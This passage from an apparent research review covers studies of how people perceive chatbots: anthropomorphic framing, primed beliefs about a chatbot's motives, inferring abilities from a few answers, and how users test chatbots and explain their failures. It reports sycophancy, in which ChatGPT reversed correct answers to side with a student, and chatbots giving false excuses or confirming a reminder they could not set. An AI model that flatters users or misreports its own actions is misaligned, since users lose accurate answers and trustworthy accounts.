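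Agreement is also a rough measure of reliance. Participants saw Theta's reply before giving any answer of their own, so nobody can tell how often it changed their minds. Calculating how often they adopted correct advice or resisted wrong advice would also require an initial answer given without seeing the reply.

Besides measuring reliance, the second study repeated part of the first. Participants rated ten of the original capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings by a similar amount, so the effect is unlikely to have been a fluke of one sample or month. Average ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with the technology may explain the fall. However, they had also switched from selecting people who knew little about AI to selecting people who used it little, which could explain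 some of the difference.

Some participants rated the capacities before working with Theta and others afterwards. Those who rated them afterwards gave lower cognitive ratings in both the companion group (5.41 against 5.83) and the tool group (4.79 against 5.33). Eight questions with an unreliable chatbot thus weakened the impression the companion video had made. Theta contradicted itself in half of its replies, probably far more often than a current chatbot would, so ordinary use may correct such a message much more slowly.

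### Changing only the words

Experiments have found that wording has much less effect than a companion video, although critics of AI coverage often object to wording, such as a journalist writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". In a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that used either human-like or computational metaphors. The framing had no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking below that of adults but above that of infants, animals and robots. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots.

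Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test between January and May 2026, with 815 US participants after exclusions. Most read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

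Before and after reading, participants answered questions on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

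With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. It weakly supported an effect on the remaining measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

A null result might mean only that a single reading session cannot change anyone's mind. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave another group unedited articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, though not all their views changed. The experiment could evidently detect a shift in opinion.

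Before and after reading, participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot. Those who read LLM articles with human-like wording did not use more of it themselves, although they would be expected to if such wording spreads from writers to readers.

### Why a video might work where wording does not

The most likely explanation is that the companion video made new claims. Its narrator said that LLMs show empathy and understand each person's situation, which gave viewers who believed this a reason to change their ratings. Someone who reads "decisions" instead of "mechanisms" learns nothing new about what the system can do. The warning articles that Hou and colleagues used fit this explanation, since their content was new to some readers and opinions changed.

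Familiarity may also limit the effect of wording. People have heard "thinking", "learning" and "intelligence" used about computers for years, and CNTI's interviewees used such words themselves, so adding or removing them in one article may change little. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that human-like language has still shaped beliefs gradually. An experiment that varies the wording in a single reading session would miss that effect.

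The experiments also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, the subject of the companion video, while Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, responsibility and risk. A reader could come to see a chatbot as slightly more human without changing their view of safety testing. The difference in measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Stone also asked about mental capacities and found no effect.

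The companion video also showed the LLM as a robot figure, while the other two showed a labelled box, so the picture may have affected people as much as the script. An experiment would separate these explanations by giving some participants the companion script as plain text and others a video in which only the verbs changed.

The evidence so far suggests that, in writing about AI, claims about what a chatbot can do deserve more attention than the choice of verb. There is little evidence on whether either would change how people use a chatbot's answers. Hou and Stone did not measure reliance, and Chen and colleagues found only one clear effect, which concerned answers that contradicted themselves.

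### Telling people what a chatbot wants

An earlier experiment varied the message given to people who talked to a working chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) asked 310 participants (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*) to try a mental health companion and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. About half talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that produces replies from fixed rules.

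Before each person used the chatbot, the researchers told them one of three things about its motives. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, people were told that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, that it had been trained to have empathy, or that it was manipulative and would act nicely to sell a service. The message did not affect which software a person used.

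People told that the chatbot cared were the most likely to believe what they were told (88%), followed by those told it had no motives (79%) and those told it was manipulative (44%). *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports a similar resistance to negative descriptions of an AI system that was not a chatbot. Participants worked better and faster when they thought the system was helping them, even though it was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

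The messages affected ratings of GPT-3 but made no reliable difference to the same ratings of ELIZA. The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
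| GPT-3 gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA is empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA gave effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

The caring message raised people's ratings of the advice by almost a full point, although the chatbot was the same. These figures all measure people's judgements, and the researchers did not test whether anyone followed the advice.

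Pataranutaporn and colleagues also proposed that a user's belief about a chatbot can change the conversation in ways that seem to confirm that belief. Someone who thinks the chatbot cares writes to it more warmly, and its replies become warmer too, because a language model builds each reply from the conversation so far. Suspicion could reinforce itself in the same way. Folk theories about chatbots would then differ from those about thermostats, since a thermostat behaves the same whatever its owner believes.

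To look for this loop, the researchers used two automated tools to score how positive or negative each message was. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative as the conversation went on, according to both tools. The evidence for a friendly loop is weaker. When users thought GPT-3 was caring, its replies grew more positive according to one tool, but the trend narrowly missed significance on the other. The users' own messages showed no upward trend on either tool, though they may have been warm from the start.

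Even the negative loop could run in a different order, because the researchers grouped people in this analysis by the motive they perceived when asked after the chat, not by the message they were randomly assigned. Someone whose conversation went badly for another reason may have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative.

The ELIZA results suggest that a message about a chatbot is likely to fail when the chatbot's replies make little sense. ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, with averages above 6 out of 7, and being told that it cared could not make up for this. The averages for GPT-3 were below 3, and its replies made enough sense for people to read either kindness or a sales pitch into them. Current chatbots are far more fluent than GPT-3, which should make such readings easier, but many users now also have years of experience to weigh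 against what they hear about chatbots.

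## How people infer a chatbot's abilities from a few answers

People can't try a chatbot on every question before deciding what to use it for, so they ask it a few things and guess from the answers what else it can do. Someone who gets a good summary of a contract may then ask about the law behind it, and someone who sees the chatbot miscount the letters in a word may not trust it with a tax form.

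Inferring abilities from a few answers works fairly well with people, because someone who can do calculus can almost always do long division. The abilities of AI systems are less even, and are usually described as "jagged". Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes areas of high competence near areas of high error, and argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people cannot tell these areas apart. This unevenness has persisted despite large improvements. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks but remains jagged.

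### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalize this inference as the human generalization function, b(x | x', f). It is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x'. If someone gave a chatbot a 60% chance of solving a physics problem, then raised that to 75% after seeing it solve an algebra problem, b is 0.75.

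These beliefs matter because they affect what people use a model for. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance and counts the correct answers. In everyday use people choose the questions, so Vafa and colleagues define performance as a sum over all questions:

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the share of people's use of the model that goes to question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not. A model therefore scores well if it answers many questions correctly or if people can tell which questions to bring to it.

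Suppose users ask three kinds of maths question equally often: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Its users notice this and use it for nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its users see it handle advanced problems, so they use it for all three.

| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Performance in use |
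| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A answers correctly | Yes | No | No | |
| Share of use people give it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B answers correctly | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Share of use people give it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 67% |

If model B can do everything that model A can and more, it can still score lower. Vafa and colleagues prove that some pattern of use will produce this reversal for any such pair, provided that B makes at least one mistake and A gets at least one question right.

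The score leaves out the questions people choose not to ask a model, which makes A look better than it is. With 100 questions of each kind, A gives its users 100 correct answers and leaves them to handle the other 200 questions themselves. B gives its users 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If a correct answer gains one point, and users could not have answered any of the questions themselves, B is still the better choice as long as a wrong answer loses less than one point. Misjudging a model does the most harm when wrong answers have serious consequences.

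### What people concluded from one answer

Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific to find out how they generalize from a language model's answers. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on topics ranging from law to logic puzzles.

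With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom should not affect how well people expect the chatbot to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind.

When beliefs did change, they changed in consistent ways. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on the survey responses. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one, which suggests that they react more to errors.

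Some respondents explained their reasoning, and a few of their explanations were folk theories. One thought the model had a database of questions it had already answered, so they expected the next question to be straightforward.

This reasoning can go badly wrong with a real model. Llama-2 70B, released by Meta in 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a plain arithmetic problem. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

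### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues next scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' performance, with higher scores meaning a better match. They varied how sure a person had to be before using a model. A person with a 50% threshold gives wrong and correct answers equal weight, while a person with a 99% threshold gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a correct one.

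| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence, because people who see a few good answers expect too much of the rest.

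The reversal in their data is small. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and at 99% the best and worst models differed by only 0.013. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, for 500 sampled pairs of questions.

The scoring method matters more, because wrong answers dominate the score at the 99% threshold and the researchers divide by the total weight available. The score is therefore close to the average doubt people would feel about the questions a model gets wrong, and getting fewer wrong barely improves it. People would have been slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's, but they would also have seen fewer errors from GPT-4, so a cautious person would not necessarily have been safer with Alpaca.

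All eight models date from around 2023, so the ranking can't be used to judge current ones. Newer models would get many more of these questions right, but the study cannot show whether people would be better at predicting the mistakes these models still make.

### Expecting what is hard for people to be hard for AI

In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues showed people answers to chemistry and logic questions from both humans and language models, without saying which were which. Respondents' confidence matched accuracy better when the answers came from humans. One explanation is that people judge an AI system by rules they learned from judging each other.

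Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for an AI system.

The rule makes sense for people. Suppose a teacher does not know whether a new student is strong or weak, and that students of each kind solve problems at these invented rates:

| | Strong student | Weak student |
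| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves an easy problem | 90% | 50% |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 10% |

A weak student is five times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem (50% versus 10%), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% versus 50%). Likewise, solving a hard problem is much better evidence that a student is strong than solving an easy one. The teacher should therefore pay most attention to failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones.

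Applying this to an AI system requires knowing which problems are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix the two kinds of difficulty:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

When λ is 0 there is no projection, and when it is 1 people simply substitute human difficulty.

To test this, they gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed easy problems about as often as hard ones. The best forecast of its chance of answering correctly was therefore roughly the same for every problem.

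In December 2023, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving a selection of the problems. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest to 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people made estimates for a randomly chosen person, and these fell more steeply, from 85% to 30%. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate, but people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

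Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one other problem and could revise an estimate. Consistent with the student example, their confidence rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large after successes as after failures.

### Why sixty results did not correct the belief

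In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects mistaken inferences about a chatbot's abilities. They gave 117 people a long run of feedback on two sets of maths problems, labelled grade-school and high-school level. They chose the sets so that the best policy was to split the work.

| | Random person | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on easy problems | 78% | 66% |
| Success on hard problems | 23% | 66% |

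For each of 60 problems, participants picked either a person or the AI and saw whether their pick succeeded. They then decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. About half saw an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others saw the same AI described as a "black box".

In the Morgan group, 34% of people gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best split of the work (55%, compared with 73% in the black-box group).

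Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the persistent errors to how people interpret the results. For example, a person might assume that the AI has a single level of ability and that problems hard for people are also hard for it. After seeing it easily beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it is more able and must therefore be better at easy problems too, so they give it those as well. It does worse than people on the easy problems but still does better overall (66% against about 50%), and the person can attribute its mistakes on easy problems to bad luck.

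Someone who starts out pessimistic never uses the AI, so they never see anything that would change their mind. In the researchers' mathematical model, a person who completely projects human strengths onto the AI never settles on using it for only one kind of problem, even when that would be best. More feedback does not help unless the person considers that the AI's strengths might differ from a human's.

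Over-using the AI did little harm in this experiment, and less than rejecting it altogether would have done. On the final 20 problems, participants would average 14.4 correct answers with the best split between themselves and the AI, 13.2 if they gave the AI every problem, and 10.1 if they gave it none.

The groups were also small. In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, the black-box description again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not lead more people to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder, so they added the school-level labels. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, although the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. More than half of the Morgan group chose the best split, so many people either did not project or learned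 not to.

### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

An older experiment offers some evidence that people think of AI as having one general ability. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recruited 203 people in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers took the AI scores from earlier language models, which they had chosen to match the human scores on each topic.

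Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, but another person to beat them by only 0.8. Participants who were shown the true score after every set still expected the AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together more than a person's, although the real patterns were similar.

In the first round with a low-scoring AI, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games had been too low to begin with. After 16 sets, their estimates had still not reached the true scores for each topic. They had learned something about how the AI's ability differed by topic, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability.

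This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which people usually inferred nothing about one question from the answer to another. But a score on 12 questions is much stronger evidence than a single answer, and all four of these topics were part of the same trivia game. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities, such as maths and physics, as closely connected and others, such as maths and literature, as separate. How far people generalize may therefore depend on which topics they think require the same ability.

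Experts can make the same kind of inference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines research that uses language models in place of human participants, warns that when a model responds like people on one task, researchers may expect it to do so on related tasks, as a person would.

### How a strange mistake puts people off

People also judge an AI system by how humanlike its mistakes seem. In the summer of 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked, so when it fails, it usually gives sound advice on a different question.

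The researchers recruited 905 people who were parents or hoped to be, and showed each person five real exchanges. The first three exchanges were the same for everyone and contained useful answers. The last two contained useless answers, which differed between groups. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was more likely to make the first kind of mistake.

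The stranger mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable mistakes did, and lowered their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the group that saw strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second had used it, so the choice of link is the firmer result.

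Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so people who turned away because of one odd mistake may have relied on it too little. Odd mistakes are at least obvious. Nobody who asked about car seats would act on advice about baby food, but a parent in a hurry might mistake advice on a closely related topic for an answer. If people prefer chatbots whose mistakes look human, they may get mistakes that are harder to catch.

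Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection irrational. Most users know little about how a chatbot works, so what they know about people is a reasonable place to start. Learning about every task separately instead would avoid some errors but take much longer.

### An experiment in which easy mistakes did not matter more

A later experiment did not find the effect on behaviour that human projection seems to predict. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered study, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults how an AI tool performed at drawing ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the easiest or the hardest diagrams.

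Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned them $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bid measures reliance. The right-hand column below gives the tool's calculated value to someone who expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration.

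| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value if the record continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected, but only slightly. The difference between one error and five was worth 20 cents in theory, but it changed the average bid by only 6 cents. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would keep bids low regardless of how good the tool was.

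People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen them on hard diagrams bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study could have missed an effect of two or three cents, but an effect as large as that of four extra errors is unlikely given this result.

The two studies may not conflict, because their designs differ. Everyone in the diagram experiment saw the same ten tasks, so moving the errors to the easy diagrams also moved the successes to the hard ones. Under human projection, failures on easy tasks should lower people's opinion of the tool and successes on hard ones should raise it, so the two effects could offset each other.

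The invented students show how failing an easy problem and solving a hard one can cancel out. The chance of that record is 5% for the strong student (10% × 50%) and 5% for the weak one (50% × 10%). The chance of the reverse is 45% for both, so the teacher can't tell from either record whether the student is strong or weak. Someone who assumed that the tool finds the same problems hard as people do could therefore have bid the same amount in either case. This cancelling out did not happen in the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that found an effect of mistakes, because participants saw either a single result or the same three successes as everyone else.

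Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation. They distinguish alignment (how well a tool's pattern of errors fits what the user expected) from clarity (how certain the user is about what the tool can do). People rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it does. When all the errors fell on the simplest diagrams, the pattern may have been surprising but easy to notice, so people still knew what the tool could do. The researchers propose testing this by making the pattern harder to spot.

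The choice of measure may matter too. In a questionnaire about how useful AI is, people's answers did become more unfavourable after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. The difficulty of the failed tasks may have changed people's opinions slightly without changing what they would pay. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Dewey experiment also found differences in behaviour.

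People may have become used to AI failing in odd ways. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy questions bid less than those who saw five errors on hard ones. Participants who followed the subject more showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, human projection may be strongest among people who have heard least about AI.

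### Predicting what an AI would choose for someone

When a question has a correct answer, people can at least discover that they misjudged a chatbot. Many decisions have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with savings or how much to give to charity. Someone who lets an AI system make these decisions has to guess whether it will choose as they would.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested such guesses in January 2025. They asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions involving small amounts of real money, then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. Participants saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it nothing about the user's preferences, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o. These are four of the nine decisions:

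| Decision | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperating in a game where each player gains by defecting | 57% | 51% | 10% |

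In all nine decisions, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In eight of them, it was between the two, but at most about a fifth of the way from people's choices to GPT-4o's. The exception was the first bet in the table, where people expected the AI to bet slightly more than they had, but it bet far less.

People also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. For every ten extra tokens someone gave the stranger, they predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more. The same pattern appeared in a sharing decision they had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, Kelly and colleagues found that people's estimates of their own scores had little connection with the scores they expected from an AI. People may find an AI that knows much more than they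 do easier to imagine than one that would make different choices.

Participants who used AI often or paid for it did not predict its choices more accurately, and they showed no sign of projecting their own tastes less. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate, so the same habit causes smaller errors when people make predictions about another person.

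The researchers use a mathematical model to show how such mistakes could lead people to delegate too much. They also show that a better AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user should delegate a decision only if the AI's choice will be within 10 units of what they want, but the user always imagines the gap to be half its true size. When the true gap is 22, they imagine 11 and rightly decide for themselves. If an improved AI narrows the gap to 18, they imagine 9 and delegate, although the true gap is still more than 10.

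The experiment measured predictions rather than delegation, so it does not show how often people make this mistake. The size of the errors also depends on the model. He and colleagues found that people's predictions were closer to the choices of some smaller models than to GPT-4o's, and newer models may choose differently again. They expect people's projection of their own tastes to last longer, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI. A chatbot that has saved notes about a user's preferences might choose more as that user would, which would make some of the projection correct.

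## What users conclude when they test a chatbot or it fails

In most of the experiments on inference, researchers chose which answers people saw, but people also test chatbots themselves. A user might ask a question they already know the answer to, rephrase a question, tell the chatbot it is wrong, or ask why it gave an answer. These tests are quick and informal, and people often start them only after something has gone wrong.

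In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for such moves in WildChat, the collection of chats that O'Brien and colleagues also used. Erdal picked out 24 conversations in which a user recognised a factual error and pursued it over several turns, and closely analysed excerpts from six of them. Users asked questions whose answers they knew, contradicted false claims, suggested reasons for an error and asked the chatbot to confirm them, and complained to it directly. Because every user in the sample had noticed an error, the thesis does not show how often people challenge a chatbot.

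Other evidence suggests that most people check a chatbot's answers only now and then. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and US who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had noticed false or misleading output. Only 9% always checked its answers, and 44% checked occasionally. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained any user feedback.

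### What each test can show

Users get the clearest result when they ask a question they already know the answer to, because they can mark the response. A wrong answer shows that the chatbot can fail on that kind of question. A right answer is weaker evidence, because widely known facts also tend to appear often in training text, and the chatbot may still fail on an obscure point. Users can also run this test only on subjects they know, where they need the least help. In follow-up interviews that Zhan and colleagues held with 12 of their respondents in early 2024, only one, a solicitor, checked nearly every response. Yet he felt "incompetent" when a reply was about something unfamiliar, and admitted that he would take it as the truth.

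Repeating a question tests how stable the answer is. If five new chats give five different dates for the same event, the model assigns no date a high probability, and the user should look the date up. The user learns less from five identical dates, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Repeating the question within one conversation is even less informative, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users, one of whom described prompting again and getting an apology followed by the same answer. Rewording the question adds another problem, because the new wording may ask something slightly different or hint at the answer the user expects.

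The result of challenging an answer is harder to interpret because chatbots tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the full chat histories of 36 undergraduates at a US university from December 2022 to January 2024. In one session of 141 turns, a student insisted on a wrong answer to a question about null hypotheses, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before ending on the student's answer. It later rejected a valid variable name in the programming language R, citing a rule backwards. About a hundred turns after the first dispute, the student insisted on a malformed file extension, and ChatGPT did not give way. A user could not have told who was right from whether ChatGPT backed down.

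A challenge to a chatbot's answer is more useful when it gives the chatbot specific information that the user can check. *Learning to Live with AI* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same chat histories, describes a student who asked how many ways the letters of "Missouri" could be arranged. ChatGPT counted four S's, the student replied that there were only two, and ChatGPT redid the calculation. The student knew the correction was right because they could count the letters. When Zhan and colleagues' interviewees tried to correct ChatGPT, four saw its answers improve and five did not. The four who saw improvement had all given it specific instructions.

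The least reliable test is to ask a chatbot why it made a mistake. One WildChat user wanted the driver page for a laptop and kept getting wrong links. When the user complained, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked a link. Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability". When a user holds the chatbot accountable, the model produces text that resembles an explanation or an excuse and is shaped by what the user said. One user asked the chatbot whether it had hallucinated and another asked whether it had deceived them, and each question contains a theory that the chatbot can repeat in its reply.

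Such questions can still be useful. The earlier answer remains in the conversation, so the model can re-examine it and may find a faulty step, which the user can then check. The model may also describe the product correctly if the developers trained it on that information or put it in the instructions. ChatGPT told the students 60 times that it had no access to real-time information, which is correct for a version without web search. But the chatbot in O'Brien and colleagues' logs confirmed a reminder it could not set, so users cannot rely on what a chatbot says about its own abilities either.

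It is also hard to tell from a log whether someone is testing a chatbot. The student in the 141-turn session entered several versions of one line of R code, each with a small change such as a missing bracket. Ammari and colleagues read this as a systematic test of ChatGPT's reliability, but the student was preparing for an exam, and the versions could equally have been the options in a multiple-choice question.

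### Noticing and explaining a failure

Users expect different things from a chatbot, so they count different things as failures. The most common complaint among the 220 people in Zhan and colleagues' survey was that answers were too simple (54%), followed by outdated information (47%), factual errors (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). The researchers call all of these "deceptive", meaning that the output can mislead, without implying that ChatGPT has any intent. An oversimplified answer may still be true, so many of these failures were more about usefulness than truth.

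Ten of the 16 people interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said the chatbot lost track of what the conversation was for, which was the most common problem. Others described invented content, or a chatbot that agreed with them when they were wrong. Users can easily miss both of these problems. One of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees asked for a list of current thought leaders in marketing and got some real names and some made-up ones. The real names made the list look sound, and someone outside marketing would have had no reason to doubt the rest.

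People who notice a failure may look for a reason. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave unpredictable, meaningless replies, then discussed the experience in interviews. Participants who had a background in computer science or already used language models regularly saw the replies as errors, while novices saw them as something ChatGPT did of its own accord.

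The nonsense also abruptly changed what participants thought ChatGPT was. It had seemed soothing and polite, but afterwards it seemed either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to people, which unsettled some participants. A person who already has the idea of a software fault can attribute a strange reply to one and carry on, but someone who thinks of the chatbot only as a polite conversation partner has to explain why it has started talking nonsense, which would be alarming in a person.

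Rapp and colleagues had a small sample, and experienced users may differ from novices in other ways besides experience. They also studied reactions to gibberish, which has become unusual, as current chatbots are much more likely to give a fluent wrong answer. Users seem to explain ordinary errors in milder terms. Nine of the 12 people Zhan and colleagues interviewed emphasised that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so cannot deceive anyone on purpose. These nine included two of the three interviewees who rated their knowledge of ChatGPT as limited, though both were already users, unlike Rapp and colleagues' novices.

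Only six of the 12 users suggested why ChatGPT produces false information. The others found it strange but offered no explanation. Three of the six thought that it tries to put together something that sounds right whatever the question, which is close to the technical account. Another thought that it misreads words in the prompt, and another that its training data contain mistakes.

The explanations in these studies fall into roughly four kinds, and each gives a person reason to do something different.

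| Explanation | Example | What it gives the user reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine error | An engineer who took false output "as incompetence" and not as a lie | Check the answers, or stop using the chatbot for that task |
| Bad prompt | A chef who saw "nothing wrong with the machine" and blamed her own lack of knowledge | Reword the request |
| Company policy | A clinical researcher who thought the company decides "how it operates and what it says" | Blame the company, or try another product |
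| The chatbot's own will | Novices who took nonsense as an autonomous act | Argue with the chatbot, or become wary of it |

The third column is an inference, because interviews like these cannot test whether an explanation changes later behavior. People can also combine explanations. When survey respondents were asked who was responsible for misleading output, 50% chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% its users. Someone who blames the designers may still think the cause was an ordinary software error, and blaming ChatGPT doesn't require believing it has a will. One interviewee held ChatGPT solely responsible simply because it was what he dealt with directly.

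### Apologies

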